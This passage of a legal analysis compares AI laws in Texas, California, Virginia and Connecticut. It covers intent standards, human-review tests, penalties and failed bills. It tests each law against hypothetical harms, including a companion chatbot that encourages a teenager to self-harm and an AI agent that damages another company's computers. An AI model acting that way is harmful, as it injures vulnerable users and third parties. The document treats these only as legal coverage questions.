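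The last prohibition, on sexual content, has two parts with different tests. One bans developing or distributing AI with the "sole intent" of producing, helping to produce or distributing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. An app made only to generate nonconsensual nude images of real people could meet that test, but a general-purpose image generator almost certainly would not. In *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, Klibanoff (2026) reports that Elon Musk's Grok was criticized for letting users make deepfake pornography, including of children, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk. Klibanoff also notes that Musk is funding Attorney General Ken Paxton's Senate campaign. Whatever Paxton's reasons, this part of the act would have been of little use against Grok, which has many other purposes. The first bill's "capable of producing" test would have fitted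 Grok much better.

The other part bans intentionally developing or distributing a system that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child. It is unclear what "intentionally" applies to. If it applies only to releasing the product, a company that deliberately releases a chatbot is liable when it turns out to talk this way. If it also applies to the conversations, the company is liable only if it meant them to happen. Courts often extend such a word to what follows it, especially where penalties are heavy. The Senate Research Center described the committee's version as covering any system "capable of engaging" in these conversations, which could have included most chatbots. The final text covers a system that "engages" in them.

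Two other provisions affect private businesses without requiring a harmful purpose. The first makes a violation of Texas's older biometric privacy law, which requires businesses to get consent before capturing fingerprints or face geometry, also a violation of the AI act. But the act also relaxed the older law by exempting AI training, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. The second provision requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. It is in a section mainly about government agencies, but its wording is not limited to public providers.

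### Duties that fall only on government

State agencies must tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, even if that is obvious. Private companies outside health care have no such duty. Government entities may not use AI to assign people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment or violate their rights. They also may not use biometric data or images gathered from the internet to identify a specific person without consent, if gathering the material would infringe the person's rights.

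The definition of a governmental entity leaves out public universities and hospital districts. A state university could therefore use AI to score students on their social behavior without violating the ban on social scoring, although the first bill would have covered it.

Legislators also considered an effects-based test for state agencies' own AI systems. The committee version of a companion bill, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 1964*, defined "unlawful harm" as arising when AI "results in a consequential decision" that harms someone in a protected class. The agency's purpose would not have mattered under that wording.

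### What counts as intent

Under the discrimination section, the attorney general needs more than a disparate impact "by itself" to prove that someone meant to discriminate. This rule applies only "for purposes of this section", so it doesn't affect claims under other civil-rights laws. The words "by itself" also allow the attorney general to use a disparity as evidence alongside something else, such as an email. The law firm Littler therefore overstates the text when it reads it as eliminating disparate impact "as a viable theory of discrimination in the AI context".

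The law is harder to apply when a company learns of a disparity and does nothing. Suppose a vendor's test shows that its hiring tool ranks older applicants lower, and the vendor keeps selling the tool because customers like it. The vendor knows about the effect but may not want it. In constitutional cases, the US Supreme Court has required proof that officials acted because of the effect on a group and not merely in spite of it. If a Texas court applied the same distinction, the attorney general would need more than the test result to prove intent. The attorney general could reply that the act must be "broadly construed" to protect people from foreseeable risks, but a court couldn't easily read that instruction to mean that knowledge is enough to prove intent.

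An intent standard can discourage companies from testing, because a bad result may later be evidence against them. The act offsets this with a defense for a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, user feedback or, if it follows a recognized risk-management framework, an internal review. The defense does not mention curing the violation, which a similar defense in Colorado's 2024 act required.

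This defense fits awkwardly in a law about intent, since a company rarely needs testing to know what it intended. The act also presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. Both provisions make more sense in a law like the first bill, which imposed duties of care. A defendant could still cite the presumption, and a court would have to decide what it means.

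### Wider coverage, harder proof

Texas's law requires intent, but it covers far more systems. Its definition of an AI system is about as broad as the one in Colorado's 2024 law. None of its four main prohibitions depends on a list of decisions or on how a developer markets its product, so the law covers a general-purpose assistant on the same terms as a purpose-built hiring tool.

The difference matters when someone deliberately misuses a general tool. Suppose a company with thirty employees instructs an AI assistant to reject every applicant over fifty. The first bill would probably have exempted the company as a small business. Under HB 149, the company has deployed AI with the intent to discriminate, and the attorney general may be able to prove that intent with the written instruction alone. The assistant's developer has a defense because the act does not hold developers liable when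 "another person" uses their system in a prohibited way.

When the landlord's employee asks an assistant to rank tenants, HB 149 covers the assistant regardless of its terms of use, which avoids the dispute over Colorado's chatbot exemption. But the employee violates the Texas act only if the request was meant to disadvantage a protected group. The tenants have no right to notice, an explanation or a review, even if the ranking is arbitrary.

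### The hiring tool

The Texas act does not cover a hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower if nobody intended that result. The law firm Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026) discusses almost the same case and concludes that a tool with skewed outcomes does not violate the act unless someone designed it to produce them. The employer may still be liable under federal employment law, though it remains disputed whether job applicants can bring such age claims.

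The first bill might not have done much better. The attorney general would have had to show that a job applicant was a "consumer" and that the ranking outweighed every other factor. If both arguments had succeeded, the vendor and the employer would have owed a duty of care, and the employer would have had to assess the tool for discrimination each year. That assessment might have revealed the problem, which HB 149 does not require anyone to look for.

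The definition of "consumer" creates another obstacle. The act requires a website where "a consumer" can complain, but its definition, like the first bill's, excludes people acting in an employment context. An employer could therefore argue that a rejected applicant's complaint does not authorize an investigation. The attorney general could reasonably respond that the section on investigations refers only to "a complaint" received through the website, but the drafters could easily have avoided the issue.

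### The chatbot and the other test harms

The manipulation ban may not reach a companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, because the ban requires intent. The case otherwise fits, since the act names self-harm and suicide, covers every kind of chatbot, and doesn't require the attorney general to identify a decision about the teenager. But the company probably aimed to keep the teenager talking. Even if its engineers knew that long, intimate conversations sometimes went badly, they did not necessarily intend to encourage self-harm.

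The attorney general would have a strong case against someone who wrote a chatbot persona to praise suicide, because the instructions would reveal the aim. The case against an ordinary companion chatbot company would be much weaker. Internal messages showing that managers saw transcripts of the chatbot encouraging self-harm and left it unchanged would help, but they would mainly prove knowledge rather than intent. The first bill's manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so it also involved purpose, but the company would not have had to intend the harm. If it deliberately designed the chatbot to feign affection and this impaired the teenager's judgment, the attorney general could have argued that the ban applied.

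The same ban comes close to covering a frontier model that helps a user towards a biological weapon, but it probably does not apply. The developer did not aim to encourage violence, and the user had already decided to seek a weapon before the model helped. The drafters used "assisting or aiding" in the section on sexual images but only "incite or encourage" in the one on violence and crime, which suggests that help alone is not enough. Fortune (2025) had described the first bill as largely concerned with discrimination, unlike California's failed bill on catastrophic risks, and the rewrite did little to change that.

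An AI agent that damages another company's computers falls further outside the act. The ban covers AI that encourages "a person" to commit a crime, but here the agent does the damage itself. The wording would fit poorly even if a company deliberately sent an agent to break into a competitor's network, though the company would be committing a crime under other laws.

### Investigations, cures and penalties

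Once a complaint arrives through the website, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. The demand can cover the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards. For several of these, the recipient need only give a "high-level description", which is unlikely to reveal a hidden purpose. But the attorney general can also demand other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation, which could include emails.

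The law firm Skadden notes in *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) that the attorney general cannot investigate under the act without a consumer complaint, but can use evidence from investigations under other state laws. The act set a deadline of September 1, 2026, for the complaint website. Duane Morris reported in late May that the site was not yet live. A June version of the Texas Attorney General's complaint page directed AI complaints to a general privacy form and did not mention the act.

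If the attorney general finds a violation, the company gets written notice and sixty days to cure it. The attorney general cannot sue over that violation if, within that time, the company cures it, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. The act does not define what can be cured. An employer could delete an instruction to reject older applicants, but that would not give the people it had already rejected another chance at the job.

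The answer greatly affects the penalties:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking a written promise about a cure
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues

State licensing agencies can also fine a license holder up to $100,000 or revoke the license, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended the penalty.

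Capriglione gave the IAPP an example that does not fit the act well. He said an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each denial. At the $80,000 minimum, the total would be $400 million. The act's discrimination section exempts most insurers, however, and a wrongful denial is a violation only if somebody intended unlawful discrimination. A court might also count one violation instead of 5,000, because the act prohibits developing or deploying the system, not each decision made with it.

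Texas planned for more enforcement staff than Colorado, which budgeted for less than half of one employee. The Texas Tribune reported before the final votes that HB 149 would add twelve positions in the attorney general's office.

### No known case under the act

Paxton does not appear to have brought a public case under HB 149 as of early December 2026. The closest is the lawsuit he filed on October 23 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters. HB 149's manipulation ban covers self-harm and violence, but Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists only two counts, under Texas's deceptive trade practices law and its law on children's online safety.

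*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it works with experts to "mitigate risks and build additional safeguards". Documentation of such work gives a company a good defense against a claim that it aimed to encourage suicide. It is a weaker defense against a claim that the company misled people about its product's safety, because that claim does not require intent to harm anyone. Paxton would also have had to give OpenAI sixty days to cure any violation of HB 149 before suing under it. The penalty he is seeking under the deceptive-trade law, up to $10,000 per violation, is about the same as HB 149's minimum for a curable violation.

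## California's rules on automated decisions

Unlike Colorado, California has no general statute on automated decisions. Legislators proposed one, AB 1018, but it never got a final vote. Instead, a company that uses software to make decisions about Californians has to check two sets of regulations, which separate state agencies completed in 2025, and a statute on firing and discipline that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Unlike the Texas act, these rules mostly do not depend on intent.

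California's rules on automated decisions differ in how much software must contribute to a decision before they apply, so one set of rules can cover a tool that another does not. The privacy regulations cover software that replaces human judgment. The employment regulations also cover software that only helps a person decide. The main duties in the 2026 statute apply when an employer relies primarily on the software's output.

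### The privacy agency's threshold

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) issued its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy statute. The duties on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as those in Colorado's replacement act. They apply only to companies large enough to be covered by the privacy act. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a company must have at least about $28 million in annual revenue, handle personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or get more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no minimum size and also applies to nonprofits.

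Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the final definition. Technology counts as ADMT if it processes personal information and its computation serves to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without *human involvement*. That term has its own test, and a human reviewer has to meet all three parts of it:

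1. The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. The reviewer analyzes the output and any other relevant information.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Under California's rules, an employee who understands a score but has no authority to overrule it does not count as human involvement. Neither does a manager who has that authority but never reviews the file.

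California's rules define a *significant decision* as one that results in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care. Colorado's 2026 act also lists insurance and government services, and it covers some decisions about price if the price limits a person's access. California's wording is harder to apply to price. If software offers a borrower a loan at 14% interest when a similar borrower would get 9%, the lender has still provided the loan, and it can argue that setting the rate was not a significant decision.

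A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must notify people before or when it collects the personal information it plans to use. The notice must explain how the technology works, what part its output plays in the decision, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. The business must let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. People can also ask for the output about them and the parameters that produced it, which is more than Colorado's statute guarantees.

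Under one exception, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The employer is the first to judge whether its tool qualifies, so an employer that has never checked for bias could wrongly refuse applicants an opt-out without either side knowing.

### What the agency cut from its drafts

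An early draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency defined automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as technology that used computation to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Substantially facilitating a decision meant supplying a key factor in it, such as a score that a reviewer treats as primary. Colorado's drafters had used nearly the same test in the bill they introduced in April 2024. Under the California draft, a recruiter who read every CV but relied mainly on a tool's score would have been using ADMT. Under the final text, the tool probably falls outside the regulations because the recruiter reads the CV.

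The drafts also covered more than decisions about jobs and loans. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* summarizes the version that the agency's board advanced in November 2024. That version covered insurance and profiling for behavioral advertising, and it would have required businesses to provide notices, opt-outs and access when they used the technology for "extensive profiling" or training. A retailer that tracked people's browsing to choose their advertisements would have had to meet these requirements even though it was not deciding whether to give them anything.

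Business groups objected to the rules, including the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), which complained in February 2025 of conflicts with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The CPPA substantially revised the rules that spring. In its final statement of reasons, it explains that it deleted the definitions of "behavioral advertising", "publicly accessible place" and "artificial intelligence", among others, because they were "no longer necessary". The duties on ADMT now apply only to significant decisions, and insurance is no longer a listed area. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the provision on human involvement as a new carve-out.

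One commenter worried that removing "artificial intelligence" would let a company claim that its algorithm was really AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA disagreed, and the definition supports its view because it covers "any technology" that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, whether it is a language model or a fixed formula. Removing "substantially facilitate" matters far more, because most businesses that use software to judge people can also point to an employee who makes the final decision.

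### A lender whose employee approves every recommendation

Suppose a lender's software recommends approving or refusing each of 200 loan applications a day. One employee must confirm every recommendation and has never disagreed with one. In an eight-hour day, the employee has an average of 2.4 minutes per application.

Under the California regulations, whether the software is ADMT depends on what the employee does in those 2.4 minutes. The perfect record of agreement is not enough to decide the question. If the employee sees only the word "refuse" and clicks a button, the software has substantially replaced human decision-making, whatever formal authority the employee has, because nobody has analyzed the output or any other information. Applicants are then entitled to notice before the decision, and to an opt-out or an appeal.

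Suppose the lender trains the employee to read the software's risk report, and the employee compares it with each applicant's income and debts before confirming, but still agrees with the software every time. This arguably meets all three conditions, so the software would not be ADMT and the lender would owe applicants nothing under these regulations. The CPPA could argue that 2.4 minutes is too short for real analysis, but none of the conditions specifies a minimum time.

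Colorado's 2026 act would probably cover both versions of the lender's process, because it lists a recommendation as an example of material influence. A refused applicant would then have the right under the act to an explanation and a human review.

The two states' laws would differ less if Colorado adopted its October draft rules, which let evidence of an independent review rebut the presumption of influence. The software might then fall outside both laws if an employee compares incomes and debts. But a Colorado lender would still have to produce evidence of the review, whereas California's agency would presumably have to prove a lack of human involvement, because that is part of the state's definition.

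California's approach gives lenders a reason to pay for a proper review, and an applicant who gets one may have less need to appeal. But people who review hundreds of recommendations tend to accept them, and the applicant cannot see whether the reviewer read the file. If an applicant receives no notice, the lender may have reviewed the application carefully or may have wrongly believed that it did.

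Many lenders can also make the simpler argument that their data is exempt. California's privacy act excludes personal information that financial companies handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this includes most of the data in an ordinary consumer loan application. The regulations list lending as a covered area, but for much consumer lending the exemption will probably matter more than the test of human involvement.

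### Discrimination law for hiring tools

Employers in California face a lower threshold under the state's civil-rights rules. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced rules that took effect on October 1, 2025, which the council presents as clarifying how existing antidiscrimination law applies to AI and other automated-decision systems. The rules cover a computational process that makes an employment decision or facilitates a human one, which is roughly the standard the privacy agency dropped. A recruiter who carefully reads each CV after seeing a score is still using a covered system.

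According to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*, the rules apply to employers with five or more employees, counting part-time and seasonal workers, if at least one employee is in California. An employer may not use an automated-decision system or selection criteria that discriminate against applicants or employees. A shop with six employees could therefore violate the employment rules by using a hiring tool that the privacy regulations don't cover because the shop is too small.

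California's rules make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defense. An employer can skip the tests, but a claimant can then use that omission against it. An employer that has never tested its tool is at much less of a disadvantage in Texas, where the attorney general has to prove intent. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-bias testing and recordkeeping among the new requirements, which is too strong a word for the testing. It describes the final rules as less burdensome than the first draft.

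The rules also extend liability to some vendors. Under the rules, a vendor can be an employer's *agent*, meaning someone who legally acts on the employer's behalf, if it does work that employers traditionally do themselves, such as screening applicants, even if it uses software to do it. State employment law treats an employer's agent as an employer, so an applicant may be able to sue the vendor directly.

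Which vendors this includes depends on the work they do. A company that receives applications, ranks them with its own software and sends back ten names is doing the employer's screening. A company that only licenses software, which the employer then configures and runs, can argue that the employer did the screening. The developer of a general-purpose language model inside that software is even less involved in the screening. Colorado's 2026 act instead makes a developer's share of fault depend on whether it intended or marketed its product for the use in question. A disclaimer helps a California vendor less if the vendor actually screens applicants.

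### From SB 7 to SB 947

Senator Jerry McNerney wanted to regulate how managers use software as well as the software's discriminatory effects. His SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covered hiring, promotion, discipline and termination. The National Law Review reports that it would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or fire someone, and would have required them to give written notice.

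Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. HR Dive quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he also thought the privacy agency's forthcoming regulations "partially covered" the same uses, but he did not explain how far. The two overlap only where no human is properly involved, as when software fires a driver automatically. The privacy regulations would usually not cover a tool that helps a manager choose whom to fire.

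McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) reports that he dropped the advance notice requirement Newsom had criticized and added a ban on predicting employees' behavior. Legislators then removed that ban and much else. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* record most of the changes. A California Legislature committee analysis gives the older definition of "worker", and Mondaq describes the prediction and pay provisions as they stood before the final amendments.

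| Element | Earlier versions of SB 947 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | workers, including independent contractors | employees |
| Trigger for notice | the employer used an ADS to "assist" in the decision | the employer "primarily relied" on an ADS |
| Predicting behavior | banned | banned only as a basis for punishing people who exercise their legal rights |
| Pay based on individual data | banned unless the employer could justify the difference | no provision |
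| Data a worker can request | a copy of the last 12 months' data | a description of the data |
| Who can sue | workers and public prosecutors, with enforcement by the Labor Commissioner | the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

The Assembly passed the bill 53–14 and the Senate agreed 28–10, according to Sen. McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. CalChamber, which led the opposition, complained about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", as quoted in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The second objection is fair, because the law does not specify when an employer relies "primarily" on software.

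The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, takes effect on July 1, 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or fire an employee. If the employer relies primarily on an ADS, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee in writing. An employer that cannot corroborate the output may not use it for the decision.

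A manager can corroborate a decision without checking whether the software's data is accurate. Suppose warehouse software recommends firing a packer because the packer's scanner recorded 60 items an hour against a target of 90. The manager may corroborate the recommendation with personnel files or witness interviews, but the law also accepts the data the software used. Looking up the scanner log and seeing the 60 would arguably be enough. If the scanner missed every third item, the packer actually handled 90 an hour, and the manager has confirmed only that the software read the log correctly.

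The law is stronger on proof. Once the Labor Commissioner has shown that an employer used an ADS to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. Placing this burden on the employer is sensible because it holds the relevant records. But someone first has to suspect that software was involved, and an employer that believes it did not rely primarily on the software has no duty to notify the packer. The penalty is $500 per violation, though public enforcers can also seek other remedies, including punitive damages.

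In the amendments, legislators removed "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a driver off from a delivery app, from the duties but not from the rule about proof, which still refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The law also defines "employ" broadly to mean "engage, suffer, or permit to work". A driver could cite both phrases to argue that the law still protects app workers. The repeated change from "worker" to "employee" suggests otherwise and is probably better evidence of what legislators meant.

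### AB 1018, the general law that did not pass

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 in February 2025. The bill came closest to the Colorado laws because it combined a list of important decisions with duties for developers and deployers, including state and local agencies. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* lists Service Employees International Union California and TechEquity Action as the bill's sponsors, and reports that the Assembly passed the bill 50–16 in June 2025.

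The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1018* show that legislators removed the bill's main safeguards in stages. The introduced version required developers to evaluate their systems' performance, let people opt out of automated decisions, and required deployers to submit their systems to third-party audits. Legislators removed the opt-out and the audits in July 2025. In September they replaced the performance evaluations with impact assessments and let developers give deployers only a high-level summary of the results.

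The bill still did not pass. Bauer-Kahan held it over to 2026 to allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to LAist. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the technology industry's concerns.

On August 21, 2026, senators also removed the impact assessments and the attorney general's right to demand copies of them. The bill now required developers to supply instructions and technical information, and deployers to provide notices, explanations and appeals. The final amendments, on August 28, brought the wording close to Colorado's 2026 act. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* shows the new definition of a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a person, the same phrase that Colorado uses. The list of covered decisions was longer than Colorado's in places,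 and included work schedules, job assignments, school discipline and home appraisals.

The last version still defined "disparate impact" as "a differential effect on a group of individuals who share a protected characteristic". On its own, this wording would cover small differences and justified ones. But the bill limited the definition to internal compliance, risk assessment and documentation, and barred anyone from using it to change the standards in civil-rights cases. The definition also had little use once the bill no longer included impact assessments.

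FastDemocracy lists no action on AB 1018 after August 30, when the bill was waiting for a Senate vote. RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026) reports that both houses adjourned on September 1. The bill therefore appears to have lapsed without that vote, even though its supporters had given up nearly everything that would have forced a company to look for discrimination, leaving the notices and appeals.

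### The five test harms in California

California's employment rules are a better fit than any law in Colorado or Texas for the hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower. They cover tools that facilitate a hiring decision, as this one does, and do not require that anyone intended the result. The state's employment statute expressly allows claimants to prove age discrimination through disparate impact, so a California applicant does not have to wait for *Mobley v. Workday* to settle whether federal law does. The applicant would still have to show the disparity, and the employer could defend the tool as necessary for the job. The vendor may also be liable if it did the screening.

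The other two California instruments add less. The privacy regulations do not apply if a recruiter properly reviews each application. SB 947's duties on human review cover only discipline and termination. Its ban on using an ADS to "violate" civil-rights law is not limited to those decisions, so the Labor Commissioner might invoke it against a discriminatory hiring tool. An employer would reply that the word "to" limits the ban to tools used for the purpose of violating the law.

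Whether California's rules cover a landlord whose employee asks a general-purpose assistant to rank tenants depends first on the size of the business. A family that rents out four apartments almost certainly falls below the privacy act's thresholds, but a property company with $40 million in revenue meets them. For that company, the assistant counts as ADMT if the employee offers the apartment to whoever ranks first without looking further, because the assistant has then replaced a human decision about housing. It does not count if the employee knows how to use the ranking, reads the applications and is free to choose someone else.

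The assistant's terms of use do not affect that analysis, so California avoids the dispute over whether a landlord's intention defeats Colorado's exemption for chat tools. AB 1018 would have created a similar dispute, because its last version excluded generative AI "not intended or advertised" for profiling people in consequential decisions but did not make clear whose intention counted.

An AI agent that works alone easily meets the privacy regulations' requirement of replacing human decision-making, much more easily than an assistant whose user reads the answer. But the regulations also require a significant decision, such as providing or denying a person a loan, a home or a job. Damaging another company's computers, for example by deleting its files, is not such a decision. The agency's cybersecurity audit rules, part of the same package, concern how a business protects the personal information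 it holds and would not make the agent's operator prevent the damage. The employment rules and SB 947 do not apply either.

None of these rules covers a frontier model that helps a user develop a biological weapon. California addresses that kind of risk in a separate law, SB 53.

A companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm makes no significant decision, so the teenager's family would look to the state's chatbot laws. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, adding to the 2025 companion-chatbot law. WilmerHale reports that SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue over violations. The family would have to prove a violation and the harm, but not that the chatbot made a decision about the teenager.

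## Virginia, Connecticut and Illinois

Virginia's legislators passed a bill in 2025 that used a narrower version of the template of high-risk systems and consequential decisions, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's legislators twice failed to pass a bill based on that template, then in 2026 enacted separate rules for particular products and uses. Illinois legislators instead amended the state's civil-rights statute to cover AI, but only in employment.

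### Virginia's HB 2094

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), House Bill 2094, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination much as Colorado's 2024 act did. Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that legislators passed the bill on February 20, 2025, to take effect on July 1, 2026. Only the attorney general could have enforced it, with penalties of up to $10,000 for a willful violation.

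Virginia's bill differed from Colorado's act mainly in its definition of a high-risk system. Colorado's definition depended on what a system did when deployed, while Virginia's covered only a system "specifically intended to autonomously make, or be a substantial factor in making," one of the consequential decisions listed in the bill. As in Colorado, a substantial factor had to be able to alter the outcome, but in Virginia the decision-maker also had to use the output as the *principal basis* for the decision. That meant using it without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human".

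It is unclear whether "autonomously" qualifies only "make" or also the rest of the phrase. A tool that advises a recruiter could be high-risk as a substantial factor under the first reading but not the second. The difference hardly matters, because an output that a person properly reviewed could not be a substantial factor under either reading.

A harder case is rubber-stamping, where an employee clicks "approve" on every recommendation without reading it. A human is involved but does not consider the decision meaningfully. In ordinary English, a decision made "without review or consideration" has neither, so the click would take the system outside the bill. The attorney general could answer that the definition lists two alternatives and that a lack of meaningful consideration is enough. Each reading makes half of the definition redundant, because a decision with no human involvement also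 lacks meaningful human consideration.

### How the wording shrinks the hiring case

Each of these phrases would have removed some hiring tools from the bill.

| Virginia's wording | Hiring tool that it excludes |
|---|---|
| "machine learning-based system" | one that scores CVs by rules a person wrote |
| "specifically intended" | a general-purpose assistant that a recruiter asks to rank applicants |
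| "autonomously" | one designed to advise recruiters, if the word qualifies the whole phrase |
| "principal basis" | one whose scores a recruiter weighs against the CV |
| "preparatory task to an assessment" | arguably, a filter that picks whom to interview |
| "consumer", which excludes an "employment context" | possibly all of them |

Suppose the tool that ranks older applicants lower uses machine learning and its vendor sold it for hiring. If the vendor instructs recruiters in its manual to check the ranking, the vendor can argue that it never intended the tool to decide anything autonomously. If the recruiter spends two minutes on each CV, the ranking is probably not the principal basis for a rejection. Those definitions would still cover an employer that let the software reject the bottom half of the list without human review, but the vendor could then call the sorting a preparatory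 task. Colorado's senators had deleted the exception for preparatory tasks from their own bill in April 2024.

The definition of "consumer" might have excluded even the fully automated rejection. The bill listed "access to employment" among its consequential decisions but protected only people acting "in an individual or household context", the same conflict as in Virginia's privacy statute. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* concluded that the bill would not apply to Virginians in a commercial or employment context. A court might have resisted that reading because it would give the reference to employment no effect.

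Virginia's bill would also have failed to protect tenants whose landlord ranked them with a general-purpose assistant. It exempted any conversational tool covered by a policy against discriminatory or unlawful content. Colorado's exemption ended once the tool became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but Virginia's would have applied even if the landlord chose tenants entirely by the assistant's ranking.

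Virginia's list of decisions included parole, probation and pardons, which Colorado's did not. But only a "person" could be a deployer, and the bill excluded governments from its definition of "person". The bill might have covered a private company that supervised people on probation, but not the parole board.

### The veto and the criticism from both sides

Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) quotes his objection to "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework". The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) lists among the concerns nearly $30 million in compliance costs for AI developers, the burden on startups, and a framework too rigid for a fast-changing industry. IAPP's *Virginia Governor Vetoes AI Bill* (2025) reports that Youngkin also pointed to steps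 Virginia had taken on the state government's own use of AI. Those steps would not help someone turned down by a private lender.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had urged the veto in a February 19 letter, arguing that regulators should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly analyzed how the bill's liability and impact assessments would affect smaller businesses. EPIC's *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* gives the group's position as "oppose unless amended". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill* reports that consumer groups considered the bill almost meaningless in practice.

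These criticisms are hard to reconcile. If few systems met the definition, few companies would have had to pay for compliance, although many might have paid lawyers to confirm they were exempt. The text supports the consumer groups' criticism, because an employer could have avoided nearly every duty by having a recruiter look at each application. The $30 million figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems it assumes would be high-risk.

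The governor did not sign the bill despite its narrower definitions, and Virginia has not passed a general AI law since. WHRO (2026) reported in February that legislators had put off most of that year's AI bills until 2027. A spokesperson for the new governor, Abigail Spanberger, told the station that AI legislation should take account of federal actions that put the state's broadband funding at risk.

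### Connecticut's SB 2 in 2024 and 2025

Senator Maroney's 2024 bill, SB 2, closely resembled Colorado's act, but its definition of algorithmic discrimination was potentially broader. The committee text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined the term as a condition in which an AI system materially increases the risk of "unjustified differential treatment or impact". Colorado's act used "unlawful" instead of "unjustified", which excludes a disparity that no civil-rights statute forbids, even if the employer has no good reason for it.

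The Connecticut bill set a narrower test for how much a system had to influence a decision. *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), from the state's business association, CBIA, described high-risk AI as a system that makes a consequential decision or is a "controlling factor" in one. An AI score that an employer counted equally with four interviewers' scores would hardly control the result. The Senate passed the bill by 24 votes to 12, according to LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and it died in the House after Governor Lamont threatened a veto.

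When the bill returned in 2025, it also covered *integrators*, companies that build another company's system into their own products. The April version placed a duty of reasonable care on developers, deployers and integrators, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On May 14 the Senate removed that duty for all three, along with the provisions on general-purpose AI.

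The rewritten version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) kept definitions of "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "consequential decision" and "substantial factor" that were nearly identical to Colorado's. It dropped "algorithmic discrimination", which was no longer needed without a duty of care. A deployer only had to notify people beforehand and, after an adverse decision, give them the principal reasons and a chance to correct wrong data. They could appeal only if the decision was based on incorrect data. An older applicant whom a tool ranked low based on an accurate CV could not have appealed.

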